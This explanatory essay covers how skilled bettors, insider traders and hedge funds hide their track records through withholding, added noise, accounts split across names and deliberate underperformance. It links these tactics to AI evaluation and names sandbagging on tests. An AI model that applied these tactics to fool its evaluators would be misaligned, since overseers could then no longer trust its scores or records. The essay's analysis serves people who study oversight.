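# Why skilled agents hide their track records, and what this means for evaluating and overseeing AI

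## Why would a skilled agent hide a good record?

A track record is the evidence of how one identifiable agent has performed over time, such as a fund's yearly returns, a surgeon's outcomes or a chess player's rating. People use track records to decide whom to hire and whom to trust with their money, which gives agents with good records a reason to show them. Yet some skilled investors, gamblers and poker players keep their results to themselves, mix misleading moves into their play, or spread their activity over several names. Concealment here means keeping some or all of a record from an audience that would use it. The motive is easiest to see in sports betting, where a company can look at a customer's past bets and decide how much to let that customer bet.

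### A bet that worked too well

*Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner, 2017) describes a way of betting on football that required no knowledge of football. Bookmakers quote odds as the amount they pay back per dollar staked if the bet wins. Fair odds are therefore 1 divided by the probability of winning, so a bet with a one-half chance has fair odds of 2.00. Bookmakers offer slightly lower odds and profit from the difference.

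The team collected the odds of up to 32 bookmakers for each match and averaged them. They took 1 divided by the average as an estimate, p, of how likely the result was. Across 479,440 matches played between 2005 and 2015, p tracked the real frequency of results almost perfectly, once they subtracted a constant of 0.03 to 0.06 for the bookmakers' margin. Then they looked for a bookmaker who was out of line with the rest. The rule was to bet whenever

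highest odds on offer > 1 / (p − 0.05)

Suppose the average odds on a home win are 2.00. Then p is 0.50, and the rule is to bet only if somebody offers more than 2.22. The team estimates the true chance of that home win at about 0.466, so a dollar staked at 2.22 gains about 3 cents on average.

In a simulation using closing odds, the last odds before kick-off, the rule returned 3.5% over 56,435 bets, while random bets lost 3.3%. The rule returned 9.9% over 6,994 bets at odds recorded in the hours before kick-off, and 5.5% over 407 practice bets without money. The team bet real money from April to September 2016, winning 47% of 265 bets and making $957.50. They report a return of 8.5%, though it comes to 7.2% on flat stakes of $50.

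Within weeks or months (the paper gives both), bookmakers began to hold the team's bets for manual inspection, refuse them, or accept only part of the stake. Interwetten would take only $11.11, Betway $10.45 and Sportingbet $1.25. The team had followed the bookmakers' rules but stopped betting anyway, partly because the bets they could still place were probably no longer a fair sample of those their strategy selected.

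If the bookmakers were judging by profit, they acted on weak evidence. At odds of around 2.3, typical of the simulated bets, the result of a single bet has a standard deviation of about 1.15 times the stake. Over 265 bets, the standard error of the average return is about 7 percentage points. The real-money profit is about one standard error above zero, and many amateurs do as well by luck. Kaunitz and colleagues put the chance that random betting would match their combined results from practice and real bets at 1 in 11. A bettor with a true edge of 5% would need roughly 2,000 such bets before profit alone made the edge clear.

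Bookmakers have a faster test. Odds move until kick-off as news and money come in, and the closing odds are a very good estimate of the real chances. A customer who regularly gets 2.20 on teams that close at 2.00 is getting a good price, whether or not the teams win. Bookmakers call this advantage closing line value. Kaunitz and colleagues do not establish how their accounts were identified, but a rule that picks only outlying prices produces an obvious pattern of bets.

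A staff memo in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) compares customers' closing line value with the limits on their stakes. Customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely than others to have a lowered limit and less likely to have a raised one. Only 0.64% of accounts were limited in December 2024, but about seven in ten of those could stake less than a quarter of the default. Over the next six months, most customers' limits stayed the same even when their closing line value had changed substantially, which gives skilled bettors a reason to start hiding early.

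British figures show a similar but weaker pattern. *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (Rhodes, 2025), written by the head of the Gambling Commission, reports that large operators had restricted 4.31% of almost 15 million active accounts. Of the restricted customers, 46.78% were in profit, compared with 25.42% of all active customers. Operators had therefore restricted roughly 8% of the accounts in profit and 3% of those in loss. They did not restrict most winners, and just over half of the customers they did restrict were losing money.

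An executive of the betting company Fanatics similarly told the Massachusetts regulator that nearly half of its limited customers were behind when the company limited them, so it could not be basing the limits on results, according to the trade site InGame. This rebuts the charge that the company punishes luck but does little to rebut the charge that it punishes skill, since a good bettor can be behind for months.

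### Who is looking

Whether a good result helps or hurts an agent depends on who sees it. Clients, investors, employers and users look at records to choose an agent, so a better record brings more business from them. Front Office Sports' *Sports Betting Influencers Are Unstoppable. Can Gamblers Trust Them?* describes how betting tipsters sell their selections to subscribers and give away a few to draw them in.

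A skilled agent may hide a good record because others copy, using its visible actions or outputs to reproduce its results without doing its work. Copying hurts the agent when the opportunity is small or short-lived, and good odds are both. About 30% of the prices on the Kaunitz team's screen had already changed by the time someone checked the bookmaker's site, and a few hundred followers chasing the same price would have made that worse. The team also copied. Instead of building their own forecasting model, they took the odds that the bookmakers' analysts had worked out and used them against whichever bookmaker's odds differed from the average.

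Opponents stand to lose what the agent wins, and they can study its record for habits to exploit. Evaluators judge the agent and decide how much it may stake, what it may do and whether it may take part. Both audiences can use a record for targeting, which means playing against the agent, attacking it, excluding it or restricting it.

One party can fill several of these roles. A bookmaker is the bettor's opponent because it pays out on winning bets, and the bettor's evaluator because it sets the limit. It also becomes a copier if it corrects its odds after seeing what a good customer backs. In Yardbarker's *When Sharps are blunt*, Bill Krackomberger, a professional gambler in Las Vegas, urges bookmakers to take a $500 bet from him and learn from it. Robert Walker, a veteran bookmaker, partly agrees. He would rather have a known expert as a customer than not, and would guarantee every customer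 a modest stake, say $100.

An evaluator can have a use for visible skill, but most betting companies seem to prefer customers who lose, and their revenue suggests why. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Sports Betting Apps Are Even More Toxic Than You Thought* (2024) describes a study of more than 700,000 American bettors in which fewer than 5% withdrew more than they deposited, while the 3% who lost most supplied almost half of net revenue. Jason Robins, chief executive of DraftKings, told investors in 2021 that "people who are doing this for profit are not the players we want", though he later said he meant true professionals. The companies reply that limiting how much a few customers can bet lets them offer better prices to everybody else. That may well be true, but those few customers still have just as much reason to hide their skill.

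A bettor who stakes only his own money has no clients to attract, so a good record on a betting site gains him nothing and can lose him his account. A fund manager does have clients to attract, but showing his record is worthwhile only while the extra business outweighs the losses to copiers, opponents and evaluators. The balance can also change over time. Once Kaunitz and colleagues had no betting left to protect, they published their method and code for readers who would give them credit for the result.

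### Ways of hiding

The simplest way to hide a record is to withhold all or part of it. A tipster might post three free selections a week and keep the rest for subscribers, so that other people can't copy them for free. An agent can also delay releasing the record until it is no longer useful to copiers. If the same tipster posted every selection an hour after kick-off, the public could check the results but couldn't place the bets.

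An agent who has to act in full view can practice dissimulation, which means adding deliberate noise to their actions so that the visible record reveals less. Isaac Rose-Berman, a professional bettor interviewed by Yardbarker, calls one version the "slow burn", in which the bettor keeps mixing ordinary-looking bets with the good ones so that the account looks normal for longer. Other professionals prefer to "smash and grab", betting as much as they can at once, because they think the first few skilled bets will expose them whatever noise they add. Rose-Berman has no figures to show which group is right.

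Fragmentation is splitting one agent's record across several names, accounts or versions, so that no single record shows its skill. Professional bettors often give surrogates a share of the winnings to place bets for them, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Krackomberger prefers to find a rich customer who loses heavily, bet through that person's account and split the profit. The account's bad overall record then hides his good bets.

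The last method is performing below one's ability while the evaluator is watching. Rufus Peabody, another professional, told Bloomberg Businessweek that in a new New York account he might spend a few weeks betting on the Yankees just before the game starts, until the bookmaker thinks it safe to raise his limit. Most of the winning bettors Rose-Berman knows place intentionally bad bets for at least the first week or two. The aim differs from that of noise. Noise makes a record hard to read, and deliberate underperformance makes it look weak. (In AI testing the word for this is sandbagging.)

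These tactics cost bettors money, because surrogates take a share and bad bets lose. Krackomberger says he finds it hard to accept a bet that he expects to lose. The tactics can also harm bystanders. Some bettors now imitate gambling addicts, because companies are slow to limit customers who look likely to lose. One of them runs a bot that logs in to his accounts between 2 and 4 a.m. every day. But play at night is also a recognised sign of harm, so faking it to mislead a bookmaker's risk department weakens evidence that could get an addict some help. Yardbarker quotes the head of the National Council on Problem Gambling on the need for tools that can better tell addicts from professionals.

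Evaluators who explain their decisions can make it easier for people to hide their skill. *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You’ll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that a Massachusetts rule, in force since June 2026, gives betting companies 48 hours to tell a customer about a new limit and the specific reason for it. In one of the first notices, reviewed in Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain*, DraftKings cited activity "indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency". The customer learns the category but has to guess which bets led to the limit. More detail would be fairer to someone limited by mistake, but it would also help someone plan their next disguise.

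### Hidden skill, hidden failure, hidden wrongdoing

A bookmaker who finds two accounts running from one phone cannot tell from that alone what the customer is hiding. It may be skill, a fixed match or laundered money. It may also be a bad record, as when a tipster whose selections keep losing starts again under a new name, which is called whitewashing. Or there may be very little to hide. In *FanDuel Voided Bill Simmons's Bets After He Admitted Proxy Betting*, Tupikova (2026) reports on a podcaster who said on his own show that he had given his login to his daughter's boyfriend.

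Combining the pieces of a split record would help show what the agent was hiding. If it was hiding skill, the complete record is stronger evidence of its ability than any single piece. If it was hiding failure, the complete record looks worse than the piece on display. If it was hiding wrongdoing, the complete record contains acts that the rules forbid, whatever their results. Only someone who can already link the accounts can make this comparison. Betting companies do try to link them, and most of the Fanatics notices that Legal Sports Report saw referred to "a network of restricted users".

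The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Sports Wagering Account Management* rules limit a customer to one account with each company and treat opening another through a proxy as a breach. The company must have procedures for closing all of that customer's accounts, but it may leave one open if it investigates and decides in good faith that the customer was not seeking a "competitive advantage". Because this exception depends on intent, a careless customer can be treated more leniently than a skilled one.

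The categories also overlap. A winning bettor who borrows a friend's account to get around a limit is hiding his skill by breaking the rules, and he makes dishonest customers harder to find. Rhodes is concerned that restrictions may push people into "multi-accounting", which weakens the controls meant to prevent crime and protect consumers.

### When the agent is an AI system

For AI systems, "agent" can mean a trained model, one version of it sold under a particular name, or a product that combines a model with instructions and tools. The company that develops the system is a separate agent, with its own reasons to show or hide results. A model that holds back on a test is therefore a different case from a company that withholds a good result, and each takes different evidence to establish. A principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that others can hold to account;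 for an AI system, this may be the developer or a customer who uses it. The record is whatever evidence people can tie to one system, such as test scores, logs of past tasks, users' ratings and incident reports. An evaluation is a test or review whose result can affect what the system may do or whether the company releases it.

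## How does a trader respond when every trade must be disclosed?

Professional bettors who place bad bets to disguise good ones have to guess how many bad bets they need. Economists have worked out an exact answer for a simplified stock market in which a trader has private information and must publish every trade. Company directors and officers in the United States are in roughly this position, because they must report trades in their own company's shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes the reports public on receipt (Gong and Liu, 2011, *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition*). Economists call the trader in these models the insider, whether or not the trading is illegal.

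### A market with one informed trader

Most of this work builds on a model that Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, set out. It has one asset, such as a share, and three kinds of participant: the insider, noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value, and market makers, who set the price and take the other side of every trade. A round of trading goes like this:

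1. The insider learns what the share will turn out to be worth, v. Everybody else knows only that v comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean p0 and standard deviation σv.
2. The insider orders x shares, where a negative number is a sale. At the same moment the noise traders order u shares, a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σu.
3. The market makers see the total, x + u, but not its parts. They set the price p at the value they expect the share to have, given that total. Competition among them keeps their average profit at zero.
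4. The value becomes public, and the insider has made x(v − p).

A large total may mean good news or just heavy buying by noise traders, so the market makers raise the price by a moderate amount, λ, for each share ordered. The insider knows that a bigger order means a worse price. She maximizes her expected profit, x(v − p0 − λx), by ordering x = (v − p0)/(2λ) shares. In equilibrium, λ = σv/(2σu). She then buys σu/σv shares for every dollar the share is underpriced and earns ½σuσv on average.

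Suppose everybody expects the share to be worth $100, σv is $10 and σu is 1,000 shares. Each share ordered moves the price by half a cent. An insider who knows the share is worth $110 orders 1,000 shares, pays about $105 each and makes about $5,000. Her average profit over all the values the share might have is also $5,000.

Kyle describes the noise traders as camouflage. If they trade twice as much, so does the insider, and her profit doubles. Her orders have the same standard deviation as theirs, so the size of an order alone doesn't identify her. She has no reason to add noise of her own, because nobody sees her order separately from theirs. By the end of the round, the price reflects half of what she knows.

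The market makers have to accept every order, so they can respond to a skilled trader only through the price. Unlike a bookmaker, they can't cut a winning customer's stake to a dollar or two. The model can therefore show what copying and close study cost a trader, but it doesn't cover exclusion.

### What copiers cost

Now let N traders know the value and trade at the same moment. Each of them expects to earn

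σuσv / (√N (N + 1))

*Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly* (Dridi and Germain, 2000) gives this formula. A single trader's profit is 0.5, in units of σuσv. One copier cuts the original trader's profit to 0.236, and four copiers cut it to 0.075. In the example, four copiers would reduce the trader's profit from $5,000 to $745.

Most of that loss comes from sharing, since five traders who split the original profit equally would get $1,000 each. The rest comes from competition. Each trader ignores how his own order raises the price the others pay, so together they buy too much. The price ends up reflecting five-sixths of their information, compared with half for a lone insider, and their combined profit falls to about $3,730.

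The formula assumes that the traders know the value exactly, trade once and care only about their average profit, and that the market makers know how many traders there are. Bagnoli, Viswanathan and Holden (2001), in *On the Existence of Linear Equilibria in Models of Market Making*, showed that for a fixed number of traders the price rule depends only on means and variances, if a solution with straight-line rules exists. They needed normal distributions (bell curves) only when the solution had to hold for any number of traders who decide beforehand whether to acquire the information.

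The assumption about timing fits copying worst. It gives copiers all of the original trader's information as early as she has it, as if they had stolen her research. Someone who works from her visible trades learns later and usually learns less, which makes a large difference to her. Dridi and Germain also solve the case in which each trader sees the value with an independent error. If the original trader knows the value exactly, but each of four copiers has an error with the same variance as the value itself, the formula gives her 0.218, almost three times what she gets against perfect copiers. Copiers who all read the same trade would share an error, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows why a trader might want her trades to be hard to interpret.

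### Why a fixed rule fails

*Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) adds compulsory disclosure to Kyle's market. After each round the insider publishes her order, the market makers revise their estimate of the asset's value, and the next round starts from the revised price. The simplest version has two rounds, with new noise traders in each.

If the insider follows a fixed rule in the first round, such as ordering 100 shares for every dollar by which the share is too cheap, and the market makers know the rule, they can work out the value from her published order. When she publishes an order for 1,000 shares, they infer that the share is $10 too cheap and is worth $110. They set the second-round price at $110 and keep it there however many shares anyone orders, because they can't learn anything new from the orders.

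But an insider who faces such market makers should break the rule. If she orders 900 shares, they conclude that the value is $109 and will sell her any quantity at that price. She would make a million dollars on a million shares, and she could buy more. Lew and Teo (2012), in *Confidential Treatment Requests*, make the same point about a fund manager who reports to a regulator what he thinks a share is worth. If the report determines a trade that then becomes public, he can make infinite profit in the next round by lying slightly. So in the two-round market, no rule that lets the market makers work out the value from the order can be an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.

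The insider's way out is to add a random number of shares, z, to her first order:

x = β(v − p0) + z

The market makers know that she does this and how large z tends to be, but they don't know its value on any given day. Game theorists call this kind of randomizing a mixed strategy, as when a poker player bluffs at random. Huddart and colleagues call it dissimulation and distinguish it from manipulation. The noise averages zero and the market makers allow for it, so it doesn't bias prices.

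### How much noise to add

An insider will choose at random only if every first order is equally good for her, since otherwise she would simply pick the best one. This condition fixes the amount of noise. Let λ1 and λ2 be the effect of each share ordered on the price in the two rounds, and let γ be the effect of each share in the published order on the market makers' revised estimate. After a first order of x, her expected profit from both rounds is

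x(v − p0 − λ1x) + (v − p0 − γx)² / 4λ2

The second part is what an ordinary one-round insider earns when the gap between value and price is v − p0 − γx. The total doesn't depend on x only if the terms in x and x² both cancel, which requires λ1 = λ2 = γ/2.

A share in the published order therefore moves the estimate twice as far as a share in the anonymous total. This ratio is right only if the insider and the noise traders contribute equally to the variance of that total. So her first order must have variance σu², which makes it look just like ordinary noise trading in size.

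The split between information and noise follows from the second round. If s² is the variance that the market makers still face after disclosure, Kyle's one-round formula makes λ2 equal to s/(2σu), and γ, which is twice λ2, equal to s/σu. The published order removes γ²σu² of the market makers' original variance. This is also s², so disclosure removes half of the original variance. Information accounts for half the variance of the order, and noise accounts for the other half, σu²/2.

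In the example, an insider who knows that the share is worth $110 buys 707 shares plus or minus a random number with a standard deviation of 707. Three of the orders she might end up placing have these results:

| First order | Expected profit, round 1 | Estimate after disclosure | Second order | Expected profit, round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 707 | $5,303 | $105.00 | Buy 707 | $1,768 | $7,071 |
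| None | $0 | $100.00 | Buy 1,414 | $7,071 | $7,071 |
| Sell 300 | −$3,318 | $97.88 | Buy 1,714 | $10,389 | $7,071 |

When the trader sells a share worth $110 for less than $100, she takes a loss, but the sale persuades the market makers to lower their estimate of the share's value. She makes the loss back by buying at a lower price in the second round.

Averaged over all possible share values, the insider's first order goes against her information one time in four. The informed part of the order and the noise are independent and have the same variance, so they point in opposite directions half the time, and the noise is larger in half of those cases. These wrong-way trades are most common when she has the least to gain. They happen 40% of the time when the share is $2.50 too cheap, 16% when it is $10 too cheap, and 2% when it is $20 too cheap.

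Lew and Teo put the insider's total expected profit at 0.707σuσv, compared with 0.878σuσv for the same two rounds without disclosure, so publishing her trades costs her 19%. If her whole secret came out after the first round, she would earn at most 0.5σuσv, the expected profit from a single ordinary trade. The noise therefore saves her a little over half of what full exposure would cost.

Disclosure still achieves much of what a regulator would want. The market makers break even, so the noise traders keep whatever the insider loses. Prices also become accurate sooner, since the first round removes 50% of the market makers' uncertainty with disclosure and 31% without it. The cost to the insider grows with the number of rounds. When the same total amount of noise trading is spread over more and more rounds, disclosure eventually halves her profit.

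The trader adds no noise in the last round, because she has no later profit to protect. Gong and Liu found that when several equally informed insiders trade under the same disclosure rule, each still randomises in every round except the last, though they earn lower profits.

### When noise is worth adding

In Huddart and colleagues' model, the insider receives private information only once, at the start, whereas most skilled investors keep learning. In *Kyle Meets Friedman*, Yan, Yang and colleagues model an insider who receives information over time. They show that this insider's problem is the same as that of a household deciding how much of its income to spend now and how much to save.

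The information an insider uses in a round is the uncertainty that her published trade removes, measured as variance. Her profit in a round rises with the square root of the amount used, so she earns more by using 0.5 in each of two rounds than by using 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other. Adding noise to her orders lets her save information for later rounds, because the published orders then reveal only part of what she knows.

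If 0.7 of the information arrives before the first round and 0.3 before the second, she uses 0.5 in the first round and saves 0.2 for the second. Noise makes up 29% of the variance of her first order, and she trades against her own information about 18% of the time. If the 0.3 arrives first, she would still like to use 0.5 in the first round, but she hasn't learned enough yet. She adds no noise and trades on everything she knows. Her total profit is 0.692σuσv, slightly below the 0.707σuσv she would earn if she could spread the information evenly.

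A predictable rule still works in that second case because the market makers know that a larger secret is coming, even though they can work out the first one from the published trade. They therefore keep raising the price as orders arrive, so misleading them no longer lets the insider buy an unlimited number of shares at a wrong price.

A trader with one big idea has more reason to hide it than a trader who expects better ideas next month. In a two-round version of the model, Yan and colleagues also find that an insider who is less sure how much she will learn later holds back more of what she knows now, just as a household with an unreliable income saves more money.

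Most copiers see less than a compulsory report would show them. In *Back-Running* (Yang and Zhu, 2020), copiers get a noisy signal of an investor's first order after it has gone through, then trade alongside her in the second round. She randomises her first order only if their signals are precise enough. The more copiers there are, the less precise the signals need to be. With ten copiers, she adds noise even when the error in each signal is nearly as large as all the noise trading in the market. If there are enough copiers and she is already randomising, more accurate signals can lower their profits and raise hers.

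These models are hard to test because a trader who randomises well leaves little trace of it. Yang and Zhu point to some indirect evidence. Korajczyk and Murphy (2019) found that high-frequency traders in Canada traded more in the same direction as an institution while it was carrying out a large order. Sağlam (2018) found that large orders cost more when brokers split them into regular sizes at regular intervals. Both results suggest that predictable orders attract copiers, but neither shows that investors add anywhere near as much noise as the theory recommends. For US shares, Yang and Zhu estimate from their model that copiers earn between $0.50 and $3 per $1,000 of retail trading, while the institutions they follow earn $7 to $8.

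### Clients and second names

The insider in these models trades her own money and wants nothing from the people who read her published trades. A fund manager needs some of them to be impressed. Lew and Teo note that disclosure helps a fund's investors judge its performance, and deliberate noise gets in the way of that. In the two-round market, the insider's first trade makes money 81% of the time without disclosure but only 63% of the time with disclosure and noise. A client who went by early results would see a weaker manager, and might leave before the second round made up the difference. A manager who depends on clients probably ought to add less noise than the model recommends, or find a way to show them what the market can't see. (Real funds can sometimes get a regulator's permission to publish a holding late.)

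In the models, the insider also trades under only one identity. Cespa and Colla, in *Market Fragmentation, Dissimulation, and the Disclosure of Insider Trades*, come nearest to relaxing this by letting one insider trade the same security in two markets. When the dealers in each market know only what happens there, disclosure affects how quickly prices become accurate just as it would in a single market. But the model still has one known insider, whose trades in both markets become public under the same identity.

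A name not covered by the disclosure rule would be worth more to her. If she could make all her trades under that name, and the market makers took this into account, she would be back in Kyle's original market, earning 0.878σuσv without needing to add noise to her trades. In the example, she would make about $1,700 more than under disclosure, so that is the most she should be willing to pay a surrogate for the use of a name.

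## Do the best investors hide their holdings?

Large investment managers in the United States must publish what they own, but they can sometimes get permission to publish part of the list late. Researchers can later compare the holdings a fund published on time with those it published late. Few other records allow such a direct check on whether skilled people hide their best work.

### What a fund has to show

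The law behind the rule dates from 1975. According to *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the rule applies to managers who control at least $100 million of certain securities, mainly US-listed shares. They must file Form 13F within 45 days of the end of each quarter, listing the number of shares in each holding and their market value on the quarter's last day. Anyone can read the form online.

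The form doesn't show trading dates or short positions, which pay off when a share falls. A fund that owns a million shares of a company and has bet against two million therefore appears to expect the price to rise. An investor who bought a share on January 2, 2026 and still held it on March 31 had until May 15, 133 days after the purchase, to disclose it. If she sold it in mid-March, the purchase never appeared on the form. She has much less need to add noise to her trades than the insider in Huddart and colleagues' model, who must publish each trade before making the next.

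The rule has barely changed. In 2020 the SEC proposed raising the threshold to $3.5 billion, but it dropped the plan after investors, companies and stock exchanges objected (Cao, Da and colleagues, 2025, *Do Hedge Funds Strategically Misreport Their Holdings?*). The SEC's March 2026 guidance keeps the $100 million threshold and the 45-day filing deadline. *SEC Announces 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) lists no planned rules on Form 13F. A separate rule would make managers report short positions to the SEC, but a court sent it back for more work, and managers now have until January 2028 to comply.

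A manager who wants more time can ask for confidential treatment, which lets the SEC see a holding now and the public see it later. She files a public form without the holding and a confidential one with it, and explains how publication would give away her strategy. She can ask for three, six, nine or twelve months, and apply again if that isn't enough. If the SEC refuses, or the period runs out, she has six business days to publish. For bets on the outcome of a pending merger, the SEC grants up to a year automatically if the manager makes certain statements in writing, as Nixon Peabody's *FAQs SEC Form 13F Enforcement Actions* (2024) explains.

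Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, kept its purchases of IBM shares confidential for two quarters while it built a $10.7 billion stake, which it revealed in November 2011. In August 2007, D. E. Shaw, a large manager of hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors), filed a form that listed no holdings, arguing that copycats were mimicking its strategies. The SEC refused its request for confidentiality in October, and the firm published 3,991 positions worth $79 billion. Although the request failed, it delayed disclosure by 76 days.

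### Are the hidden holdings better?

*Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide*, by Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, is the largest study of confidential treatment, and it includes both cases. Its final sample, covering 1999 to 2007, has 52,272 ordinary filings by 3,134 institutions and 1,554 confidential filings by 232 of them. Hedge fund firms made up about 30% of the institutions but made 56% of the confidential filings. When these firms hid holdings, they hid about a third of their portfolio by value.

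The team then compared the returns on hedge funds' hidden and visible holdings, after adjusting for what the funds could have earned without skill at picking stocks. Over twelve months, returns on the hidden holdings were between 5.2 and 7.5 percentage points higher. Aragon, Hertzel and Shi (2013), in *Why Do Hedge Funds Avoid Disclosure?*, also found that confidential positions beat their benchmarks while secret. Managers were more likely to hide shares that are hard to trade without moving the price, where others could profit by buying first.

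Managers don't seem to be hiding these stocks out of embarrassment. Fund managers sometimes sell their worst stocks just before a reporting date so that clients won't see them, a practice known as window dressing, and confidential treatment would let them hide those stocks without selling them. But the hidden stocks had done relatively well beforehand, and embarrassment would not explain why they went on to beat the funds' other holdings.

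The 17.4% of requests that the SEC turned down provide another test. When a refusal forced a hedge fund to publish within 180 days, the stock rose by about 1% on average. Prices did not move noticeably when funds published by choice after a similar delay. The refused requests therefore seem to have contained good news that investors didn't yet know. However, the SEC was more likely to turn down requests that covered large positions or came from funds with a history of refusals, so the 1% may not hold for a typical hidden stock.

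Some of the evidence is weaker. Agarwal and colleagues found that hidden stocks were more likely to be involved in mergers, which they take as a sign of private information, but the automatic grants for merger bets would produce that pattern anyway. Hidden stocks were also more volatile than visible ones, so some managers may have been hiding risk from their clients. The funds' own buying could also explain part of the extra return, since heavy buying pushes up a price, and the funds traded about three times as much in the hidden stocks and took almost three times as long to finish buying. But a price that rises only for that reason should tend to fall back once the buying stops, and the hidden stocks were still ahead after a year.

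The two studies support the claim that funds hide their better ideas. They don't show that funds that hide are better than funds that don't, because the main comparison is between two parts of the same portfolios. The heaviest users of confidentiality were large funds that traded a lot. A hedge fund at the 75th percentile for size was 2.7 percentage points more likely to make a confidential filing in a given quarter than one at the 25th percentile, and the same difference in turnover added 3.2 points. Large funds that trade often move prices more when they trade, whether or not they have special information.

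### Corrections that come too late

Asking the SEC for permission to hide holdings takes work, and the SEC may refuse. A fund could instead file a wrong list of holdings and correct it later. Cao and colleagues looked for this in the filings of 1,550 hedge fund firms from 1999 to 2018. The firms filed 2,043 corrections, which the SEC calls restatements, and 2,051 confidential amendments. The average restatement covered 72 holdings, compared with 24 for a confidential amendment. About 40% of the firms had filed at least one restatement, while only 5% had used confidential treatment.

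Many restatements are surely honest. Only 90 came with an explanation, and those include "wrong file was uploaded" and "data lost". Honest corrections shouldn't predict returns, because a clerical error is as likely to involve a stock about to fall as one about to rise. But the restated holdings beat a standard benchmark by 0.036% a day, or about 9% a year. Between the original filing and the correction, they beat it by 0.185% a day, and by 0.422% a day when the correction came in the next quarter. At 0.422% a day a stock would more than double in a year, so that pace can only have lasted for short periods.

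Cao and colleagues think some funds are still buying a stock when the form is due. Such a fund reports too few shares, finishes buying, and corrects the form once the news is out and secrecy no longer helps. Companies did publish more news than usual between the original filings and the corrections. Prices also kept rising for five days after a correction, possibly because copycats saw it and bought.

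The theory fits purchases better than sales. If funds also misreported to hide selling, the stocks they were selling should have done badly afterwards, but on average they didn't. Cao and colleagues suggest that funds made some of those sales only to raise cash, or that funds with bad news about a company bet against its shares instead. They also found that funds filed fewer restatements after the SEC refused more of their confidentiality requests or people downloaded their forms more often. Those funds may have become less willing to mislead, or they may equally have started checking their figures.

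Cao and colleagues compared the return on each fund's original list with the return on its corrected one. The average difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But funds whose corrected list did better than the original beat funds whose corrected list did worse by about 0.4% a month in the next quarter, and they attracted more money from clients. So misreporting may add little for the typical fund, but the funds that use it to hide good trades have some skill. A fund that misreports on purpose is breaking the rules and deceiving the regulator as well as its rivals. The team found no case of a fund being penalized over a restatement.

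### What copying costs

Copying a published portfolio works well. *Copycat Funds* (Frank, Poterba and colleagues, 2004) calculates what an investor would have earned in the 1990s by buying whatever a group of expensive mutual funds had just disclosed. The original funds earned more before expenses, but after expenses the copycats did about as well, and possibly better, because they had no research to pay for.

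But a copycat can do well without harming the investor it copies. A better test of harm came in 2004, when the SEC made mutual funds publish their holdings every quarter instead of every six months. Agarwal, Mullally and colleagues (2015), in *Mandatory Portfolio Disclosure, Stock Liquidity, and Mutual Fund Performance*, found that performance fell more at better-informed funds after the change, especially if they held stocks the public knew little about. Shi (2017), in *The Impact of Portfolio Disclosure on Hedge Fund Performance*, studied hedge funds that had to start filing Form 13F when they crossed the $100 million threshold. Their performance dropped, and their returns became more like those of other funds with the same style. Funds often cross the threshold after a good run, so some decline was likely anyway, but Shi found that neither this nor the funds' growth explained the whole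 drop.

How much a fund loses from disclosure depends on whether it has finished buying. Suppose it owns $50 million of a stock and wants another $50 million when disclosure raises the price by 1%. The rest of the purchase now costs about $500,000 more. The shares it already owns also rise, but if the fund was right about the company, they would have risen eventually anyway. Once the fund has bought everything it wants, copycats help it by raising the price sooner. That would explain why a fund might hide a position while it is buying and be happy to publicize it once it has finished.

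Disclosure can also hurt a fund that has no special knowledge. If rivals know a fund is in trouble and can see what it owns, they can sell first and buy back after its forced sales push the price down. In August 2007, many hedge funds that traded by computer model were trying to sell similar portfolios at once, and several blamed published holdings for making their losses worse.

### What silence reveals

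Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) worked out an argument, which economists call unravelling, that implies a secretive manager is probably not a good one. A client might conclude the opposite if hidden holdings tend to be good ones.

Suppose managers' skill is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each manager can prove her score at no cost. Clients pay according to the skill they expect. If every manager stays silent, clients expect 50, so every manager above 50 does better by proving her score. Clients then know that the silent managers are all below 50 and expect 25, which gives every manager above 25 a reason to prove her score too. This repeats until only the very worst manager has nothing to gain, so clients should conclude that a silent manager has little skill.

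The argument assumes that clients know the manager has a record to show and that disclosure is free. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) showed that a flat cost changes the result only a little, and the silent managers are still the weakest ones. If proving a score costs 10 points' worth of pay, managers below 20 stay silent, because managers at exactly 20 get 10 whether or not they disclose.

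But when the cost of showing a record rises with skill, as it does when rivals copy only the best, the best and worst managers can both stay silent while those in between show their records. Suppose that clients pay $1 million a year to a manager they know to be poor, $4 million to a good one and $6 million to a brilliant one, and that each kind is equally common. Nobody copies the poor or the good managers, but a brilliant manager who shows her record loses $6 million to copycats. She stays silent, and so do the poor managers. Clients can't tell the two apart, so they pay a silent manager the average, $3.5 million. Good managers show their records because they can get $4 million that way.

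If the brilliant manager would lose only $3 million to copycats, either disclosure or silence can last, depending on what clients expect. If clients assume that silent managers are poor, she does better to disclose and keep $3 million than to stay silent and earn $1 million. If they expect brilliant managers to be silent, she earns $3.5 million by staying silent and has no reason to disclose. Wagenhofer (1990), in *Voluntary Disclosure with a Strategic Opponent*, also found that both full and partial disclosure could be stable when a company must consider both its investors and a rival.

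People can easily misread an omission when they don't know the reason for it. In August 1997, Berkshire's public form left out its well-known 8% stake in Wells Fargo because Berkshire had put the stake in a confidential filing. Traders seem to have thought Buffett had sold, and the bank's shares fell 5.8% in an hour. The SEC tightened its conditions for confidentiality the next year. Since January 2023, the public form has also had a box to show that the manager is requesting confidential treatment, so readers at least know that something is missing.

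### Funds that stay out of the databases

Hedge funds offer a rough test of the two predictions. They don't have to publish their returns, but many send them to commercial databases that investors use to find funds. If unravelling works, the funds that stay out should be the weak ones, but if the best funds also have something to lose by disclosing, some of them should stay out too.

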